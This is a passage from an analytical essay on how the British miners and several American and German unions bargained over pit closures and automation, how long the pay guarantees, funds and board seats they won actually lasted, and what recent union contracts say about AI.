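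But the miners did not trust the government much. An official wrote in 1981 that they regarded a Conservative government as a natural enemy with scores to settle. During the strike the NUM demanded that the government honour the Plan for Coal, and Peter Walker, who had replaced Lawson as energy secretary, told Parliament that its basic objectives were already the government's policy. Both sides could claim to support the Plan because it did not specify what would happen to a pit that had coal but lost money.

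NACODS is the more troubling example because it could have closed every pit in the country by striking, but it settled for an independent review whose recommendations were not binding. Unlike the striking miners, its members had not gone seven months without pay, and perhaps they did not want to lose their wages. They may also have expected the Board to follow the reviewer's recommendations.

### Costs, determination and mistakes

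The government attributed the closures to cost. According to the May 1984 briefing, some pits produced coal at three or four times its market price. Demand was about 40 million tons below what the Plan had expected. In the long run, Britain almost entirely stopped using coal. The last three large deep mines closed in 2015, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026). No settlement in 1974 or 1984 could have kept most pits open until today.

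Cost is a weaker explanation for the speed of the decline. The number of miners fell by a quarter in the ten years before the strike and by half in the four years after it began. Yet coal still produced about 70 per cent of Britain's electricity in 1987. The Board was getting that coal from fewer and more productive pits, some built with the investment the miners had won in 1974. A stronger union could have slowed the closures, as West Germany's coal union did. The second collapse, from 1992, owed more to the newly privatised electricity companies, which were building gas-fired power stations. It would probably have happened even if the miners had won in 1985.

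Some pits may have closed too soon. At the end of 1995 private companies were running 32 large deep mines, twice as many as British Coal had run a year earlier. A few of these had always been private, and the two counts may use different definitions, but companies did reopen several pits that British Coal had given up.

Vinen's documents show more hesitation than another explanation, that Thatcher was determined to beat the miners, would suggest. She favoured the retreat in 1981, and at the end of that year wanted to rule out a strike in 1982. Several of those who did most to prepare were civil servants who remembered Heath's defeat, and Walker had been close to Heath. The government became bolder after it won the 1983 election with a large majority. By then its stocks were high and the next election was years away.

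The NUM also made mistakes. It began the strike in spring, when electricity demand was about to fall, and it did so without a ballot, which the government itself estimated would have kept the miners united. Scargill may have feared losing a fourth ballot. Opinion polls that spring suggested that he might have won, but three quarters of Midlands miners had voted no two years earlier, and they might not have joined a strike backed by only a narrow national majority.

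These explanations are largely compatible. High costs made pit closures likely, coal stocks helped the government withstand a strike, and the lack of a national ballot gave Nottinghamshire miners a reason to keep working. These conditions left the miners so exposed only because their protections depended on their ability to strike.

### What 1974 could have secured

The miners were at their strongest in the spring of 1974, when Heath had just lost office, oil was expensive, and a minority Labour government wanted their cooperation. Some of the gains they made then lasted longer than others. Prices rose by more than 40 per cent over the next two years, which would have wiped out the gain from a single 35 per cent pay rise without further rises. The pneumoconiosis compensation was paid to the men as money, which no later government could take back. The investment arrived but did not protect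 the men in older pits.

A law giving an independent body the final say over closures would have been stronger than the Plan. It might not have survived the 1983 election, since a British government with a large majority can repeal almost anything. But a repeal would have been public and would have threatened every coalfield at once, including Nottinghamshire, so it would have been a better occasion for a strike than the closure of one pit in Yorkshire.

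The miners could also have bargained over the source of the government's future strength, as Chadefaux's states do, by asking for a limit on coal stocks or for the power stations to stay dependent on British coal. Varley approved a large new coal-fired station, Drax II. When an MP complained that a minister could refuse the electricity board permission to burn other fuels but could not make it burn coal, Varley offered only further talks. A limit on stocks would have been hard to win, because no government could easily tell voters that it had agreed to be short of coal in winter.

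Money in a fund would have been harder to withdraw. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Notes on coal for PMQs* (1983) lists £4.6 billion of investment in the industry between 1974 and 1983. A fifth of that, put into a trust for the miners, would have come to about £4,600 for each man employed in 1983, before any returns. That is much less than the redundancy payment a long-serving miner could get a year later, but he would not have had to give up his job for it, and the trust could have paid younger men too. The pension scheme suggests that a fund of this kind can survive its members' defeat, though a government may take part of the growth.

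There is little sign that anybody asked for a fund to compensate miners for pit closures. The National Union of Mineworkers wanted to keep pits open, and asking for such a fund would have looked like an admission that they would close.

The miners had at least one more chance. In February 1981 the government gave way within a week. Power stations in England and Wales then generated more than four fifths of their electricity from coal, and stocks were low. The union could have insisted on binding reviews before anyone went back to work. Peter le Cheminant, an official who wanted ministers to stand firm that week, told them the timing and the issue were the best they could have hoped for. The government waited three years and found that he was wrong about the timing.

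## Unions that bargained over their own replacement

The British miners went on strike to stop pits closing, but other unions accepted that machines would take many of their members' jobs and bargained for protections in return. These unions saw the loss coming, thought it worth bargaining over and acted together, so they avoided most of the failures that could stop a public from acting in time. Several of their agreements are now old enough to show what happened to the protections.

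### Five bargains

| Union and year | Leverage at the time | What it gave | What it got | People covered | Twenty years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American mineworkers, 1950 | 370,000 on strike, two weeks' coal left | No resistance to machines | Higher pay and a payment per ton into a health and pension fund | Miners and their families, as far as the money went | Fund still paying, with about two thirds fewer miners |
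| German coal and steel workers, 1951 | Overwhelming votes to strike | Dropped the strike | Half the seats on company boards, by law | Everyone at the larger firms, including later recruits | Law in force, with coal jobs down by more than half |
| West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Could close the Pacific ports | Rules that kept extra men on each job | A $29 million fund for pay guarantees, early retirement and other benefits | Men fully registered at the time | Fund gone, replaced by a weekly pay guarantee won in a later strike |
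| New York printers, 1974 | Little | Freedom to use any technology | Jobs for life | 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes | Cancelled at one newspaper in 1992 |
| Car workers at General Motors, 1984 | Could shut the company's plants | Modest pay rises and no bar to automation | Continued pay for workers whose jobs disappeared (the Jobs Bank) | Workers with at least a year's service | Still paying, but ended in 2009 |

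Every union except the printers' could still do its employers serious harm when it signed. The outcome depended largely on who had to keep the promise and what money they had to keep it with.

### A promise from one employer

In May 1974 the New York printers went on strike at the Daily News and found that the newspaper could print two million copies a day without them, according to History of Information. Two months later they approved a contract with the News and the New York Times by 1,009 votes to 41, Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported. The contract ran for 11 years, let the publishers introduce any technology and guaranteed current employees a job for life.

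This was a generous deal for a union that had just lost its main threat, likely in part because the publishers wanted labor peace while they changed over. The Times still had 160 Linotype machines, which cast type from molten metal, and did not print its last Linotype edition until July 1978 (dates from History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). Workers may therefore keep some bargaining power for a few years after a machine can replace them.

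The printers' job guarantee bound anyone who bought the paper, and the publisher Robert Maxwell accepted it when he took over the News in 1991. His companies collapsed that December and the News went into bankruptcy, where no buyer would take on the guarantee. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992), 167 guaranteed printers remained, with an average age of 58½. They cost $9.3 million a year, and even their union agreed that 108 people could do the work.

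A 1984 law made it harder for bankrupt employers to cancel union contracts, but a judge could still cancel one if the employer's proposed changes were necessary and the union had refused them without good cause. The bankruptcy judge cancelled the printers' contract in October 1992. The U.S. District Court's *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992) reversed her decision because the buyer had made a worse final offer the night before the hearing. The Second Circuit's *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992) then reinstated the cancellation. The appeals judges wrote that they had no convincing answer to the union's question about what such guarantees mean, "except perhaps that nothing is forever today".

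The appeals court made the buyer keep its latest offers to the printers open. These included 80 jobs at first, falling to 15 after about four years, and early-retirement terms. Together they were worth about $30 million, or $180,000 per printer. If the 167 printers had retired at an even rate until 2012, the guarantee would have paid them roughly $93 million at 1992 rates. By that estimate, they lost about two thirds of what they were still owed. Until then, the guarantee had worked for 18 years. In the last two of those years, the News cut its other groups of staff by between 21 and 58 per cent, and the printers by 13 per cent.

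The car workers' promise ended in much the same way. Under the Jobs Bank, General Motors (GM) kept paying workers whose jobs were lost to automation, outsourcing or efficiency drives, and the other Detroit carmakers adopted similar schemes. About 12,000 people were being paid this way in 2005. When GM and Chrysler needed government loans in December 2008, the union offered to suspend the Jobs Bank. The government made ending it a condition of the loans, and it closed early in 2009.

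In 1994, Boston Globe staff accepted a lifetime job guarantee in place of an older ban on layoffs (Poynter, 2009). In 2009 the owner said the paper could not survive unless the guarantee ended, Fox News reported, and the union gave it up that summer.

These employers broke their promises when they ran short of money. A company that grows rich from AI might not have that excuse. But workers who lose their jobs to AI may have been made promises by companies that AI is driving out of business, while the profits go to others.

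### Money in a fund

The mineworkers tried to tie their protection to the industry's output. In early 1950 the country had about two weeks' supply of soft coal left, according to Time's *Power of Persuasion*. The New Zealand Press Association's *Signature By Union And Owners* reported that the March settlement raised pay by 70 cents a day and the owners' payment into the union's welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents a ton. *Mechanization Agreement* (David, 2024) explains that the union agreed not to resist machines in return for a share of the proceeds. Its president, John L. Lewis, expected fewer miners on higher wages and thought the exchange worthwhile.

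He got what he expected. Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract* reports that the miners' daily wage rose from $14.75 in 1950 to $24.25 in 1958, although output fell by a fifth.

A payment per ton is a clever form of protection against automation because it does not shrink when a machine replaces a miner, but it does shrink when customers switch to oil. The rate also stayed at 40 cents from 1952 to 1971, while consumer prices rose by about half. According to a U.S. Supreme Court summary, the fund's rules let its trustees adjust benefits to fit the money available and did not guarantee health care for life. In the early 1960s the trustees withdrew health cards from miners whose employers had stopped paying in, so some of the people who most needed compensation for the industry's decline were among the first to lose it.

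Cecil Roberts, a later president of the union, told Congress in 2019 that Lewis had promised miners pensions and health benefits for life (Roberts 2019). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massey Coal Co., Inc. v. Barnhart*, no contract explicitly promised lifetime health benefits until 1974. By then, many of the companies that had benefited from the labor peace of the 1950s had left mining. Justice John Paul Stevens later wrote that the peace had depended more on "the value of a handshake" than on written documents.

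In 1992 Congress passed the Coal Act to rescue the health care of more than 100,000 retired miners and dependants, and charged the miners' former employers for it. In 1998, in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not constitutionally charge one company that had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965. Congress intervened again in 2016 and 2017, after more bankruptcies.

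The pension plan was in worse trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Health and Pension Benefits for United Mine Workers of America Retirees* (2019) counted 3,857 working members and 86,240 pensioners in the 2017 plan year. Employers paid in $30.1 million and the plan paid out $613.8 million. Its trustees expected the money to run out in 2022. In December 2019 Congress let the Treasury top up the plan and raised the yearly limit on its transfers from $490 million to $750 million, according to PLANSPONSOR's *American Miners Act Included in Budget Bill*. The Heritage Foundation's *6 Things Every American Should Know About Congress' Bailout* objected that taxpayers were rescuing one union's plan and encouraging others to be reckless.

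A strike by fewer than 4,000 miners could not have forced Congress to act in 2019. But retired miners could vote, and they were concentrated in a few coal states. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, represented one of those states and backed the pension bill. Votes seem to have protected the British miners' pensions too.

The car workers allow a clearer comparison of money and promises, because the same employers provided both. In 2007 the Detroit companies agreed to fund an independent trust that would take over retired workers' health care. GM and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, before they had finished paying. The trust accepted large shareholdings in both companies in place of much of the money, cut some benefits and still pays for retirees' care. The companies' promise, the Jobs Bank, ended for good in 2009. The comparison isn't perfect, since the government, which lent the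 companies money, had political reasons to look after the retirees.

### Seats on the board

West German steelworkers held half the seats on the boards of the big steel firms under an arrangement dating from the British occupation. When they feared losing those seats, more than nine in ten members of the metalworkers' union voted to strike, and the miners' union then did the same by a similar margin. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer settled in January 1951, and parliament passed a law that spring.

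The law covers coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees. Workers and shareholders have equal numbers of seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers, and a neutral member can break a tie. A company also cannot appoint its labour director, the manager in charge of personnel, against the votes of most of the workers' representatives. This arrangement, called co-determination, differs from a pay rise or a fund because it gives workers a say in decisions that nobody foresaw when they won it.

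The law is still in force after 75 years, but its reach has shrunk because companies that moved into other businesses could fall outside it. Parliament amended it several times to slow this down. The unions also failed to extend it to other industries, where a second law in 1952 gave workers only a third of the seats.

Hard coal mining employed about 600,000 Germans in the late 1950s, and the last mine closed in December 2018 despite co-determination, which gave miners half the seats on company boards. The industry shrank mainly through early retirement and transfers to other work, with very few forced dismissals and heavy subsidies from taxpayers. France, which had no such law, also relied on early retirement before closing its last coal mine in 2004, so co-determination cannot fully explain how German miners avoided mass dismissals. It did, however, let German unions press for this approach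 inside the companies as well as through public protest.

### A hold on the ports

The West Coast dockworkers also kept a protection for more than half a century, for a different reason. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could use labour-saving devices and no longer had to hire men they did not need. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a joint fund that already held $1.5 million.

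The terms were less secure than they sound. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would fall in proportion. The pay guarantee covered work lost to machines but not work lost to a fall in trade, so an employer could dispute the cause. Each day of unauthorised stoppage could also cost the fund up to $13,650, about a day's share of the employers' yearly payment, so a union that struck to defend the deal would have lost part of it.

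The agreement expired in 1966 and the two sides renewed it for five years. By then ships were carrying more of their cargo in containers, which needed far fewer men to load. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) reports that about 15,000 dockworkers began their first coastwide strike in 23 years on 1 July 1971, closing the ports for a total of 134 days. They won a weekly guarantee of 36 hours' pay for fully registered men and 18 hours for a lower class of worker. The employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year.

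The dockworkers also won a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other people packed near the ports, to help pay for the guarantee. A federal judge struck down the tax within months. Meanwhile, a government board that controlled wages cut the dockworkers' first pay rise from 72 cents an hour to 42.

The weekly guarantee still covers workers who lose hours to technology, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. In the same contract, the union accepts that robots will replace some equipment operators, and its members have the right to maintain and repair the machines.

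Containers eliminated most of the old dock work, but cargo still had to pass through a few ports, so a much smaller workforce could stop trade along a whole coast. The guarantee has lasted because the union has been able to defend it at each renewal. It therefore offers little evidence about what happens to a protection after workers lose the leverage behind it.

### Members and successors

The 1960 dock agreement covered "present fully registered" men, which left out the lower class of registered workers, casual labourers and anyone hired later. The printers' guarantee covered only current employees. Such limits suit both sides because the employer's costs fall each time a covered worker retires, and the people who will never be hired have no vote on the contract.

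Temporary protection often lasted long enough for the members themselves. The 167 printers who remained in 1992 had been about 40, on average, when they won their guarantee, and most had spent the bulk of the rest of their working lives under it.

Without new recruits, the union had fewer members each year to defend the agreement. The district court quoted a 1974 New York Times comment that predicted a "slow slide into oblivion by the printers' union". APWU (2003) reports that the printers' national union shrank from about 120,000 members in the late 1960s to 45,000 in 1986, when it merged with the communications workers. The Washington Post had about 500 printers left in 1980. It offered them buyouts every two or three years, and the last of them took severance pay after their contract expired in late 2000.

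The German law covers whoever holds the job, which in principle avoids this problem, but the right disappears if the job does. A German born in 2000 gained nothing from the miners' seats on the board if there were no mines left to work in. To protect people who will never be hired, a public would have to base protection on citizenship or residence, which no union contract can do.

### Contracts on AI

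American unions have begun to bargain over AI in the same way, usually for a few years at a time.

| Contract | Main terms on automation | Runs until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenwriters, 2023 | Studios cannot make writers use AI or treat its output as a writer's work | 1 May 2026 |
| Film and television actors, 2023 | Consent and pay for digital replicas | 30 June 2026 |
| Las Vegas hotel workers, 2023 | Notice of new technology, and $2,000 per year of service for those it replaces | 2028 |
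| West Coast dockworkers, 2022 | Robots allowed, with repair work and the weekly pay guarantee | 1 July 2028 |
| Video-game performers, 2025 | Consent for digital replicas, which performers can suspend during a strike | 2028 |
| East Coast and Gulf dockworkers, 2025 | No full automation | 30 September 2030 |

The screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and the film actors for 118, and both had to bargain over their terms again in 2026. The East Coast dockworkers closed their ports for three days in October 2024 and settled the automation terms the following January. Their previous contract had also banned fully automated equipment, but the ban lasted only as long as the contract. Like the miners, they also have a royalty, which the union first won around 1960 and employers still pay on containerized cargo.

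The video-game clause lets performers withdraw consent for the use of their digital replicas during a strike. Otherwise, a studio could use the replicas to record new lines, and the strike would put little pressure on it. The clause helps only against studios that need those particular voices, because a studio that can create a convincing voice from scratch doesn't need the performers' consent.

Rules about notice and consent can be enforced. Axios reports that when Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without its union's permission, the journalists forced the company into arbitration, and it dismantled the tools. The president of their union, the NewsGuild, says the union has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit terms on AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* reports that other unions have won limits on surveillance and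 protection against job loss.

Most of the contracts in the table restrict how employers use machines, but few give workers a share of the earnings from them. All six expire by the end of September 2030, and Amodei suspects that AI able to do most or all jobs will exist by about then. If he is right, unions could be renewing these terms just as employers stop needing their members. Unions will have several more rounds of bargaining to improve the terms if Leicht is right.

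Some unions have tried to get laws instead. AFP's *US labor unions fight to contain AI disruption* (2025) reports that California's governor twice vetoed bills to keep driverless trucks off public roads, despite lobbying by the Teamsters, the drivers' union. Within hours of taking office, President Trump cancelled Biden administration guidelines that encouraged employers to be open about AI and to involve workers in decisions. A retail union official told AFP that most of the labour movement lacks the bargaining power of dockworkers and actors, who are unusually strategic or visible. Most American workers have no union.

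### How far the cases can be trusted

Employers probably kept such deals more often than the famous cases suggest, because broken promises are better documented. The printers' guarantee is easy to study because three courts ruled on it, while an employer that paid a worker until retirement gave nobody a reason to sue.

A successful agreement can also get credit for gains that had other causes. AJOT (2023), a trade publication, presents the 1960 dock agreement as a model and argues that East and Gulf Coast ports missed the same gains because their workers resisted. But AJOT also attributes the Pacific ports' boom partly to growing trade with Asia, which would have favoured those ports anyway.

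These cases leave out a third group, the workers who won no protection. Some had unions that asked for it and got nothing, so there was no memorable agreement to record, and many occupations had no union at all. Leaving these workers out makes bargaining look more successful than it was. A fairer test would take every union contract signed in a single year that mentioned new machinery and trace what the members received over the next twenty years.

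The other difficulty is that a union is far smaller and better organised than a public. The New York printers could fit into one hall to vote, and each of them knew that his job was at stake. Their success in acting in time is weak evidence of whether millions of people in different occupations would do the same.

Once a deal exists, a public has some advantages over a union. A government cannot be sold to a buyer who refuses its obligations, and a majority of voters can pass laws that the German unions could only demand. But the mineworkers' funds survived because taxpayers could afford to rescue them. Even at its limit of $750 million a year, the 2019 scheme costs a little over $2 per American. If a whole public's protection failed after automation, there would be no larger group of taxpayers to rescue it, and the money would have to come from whoever owned the machines.
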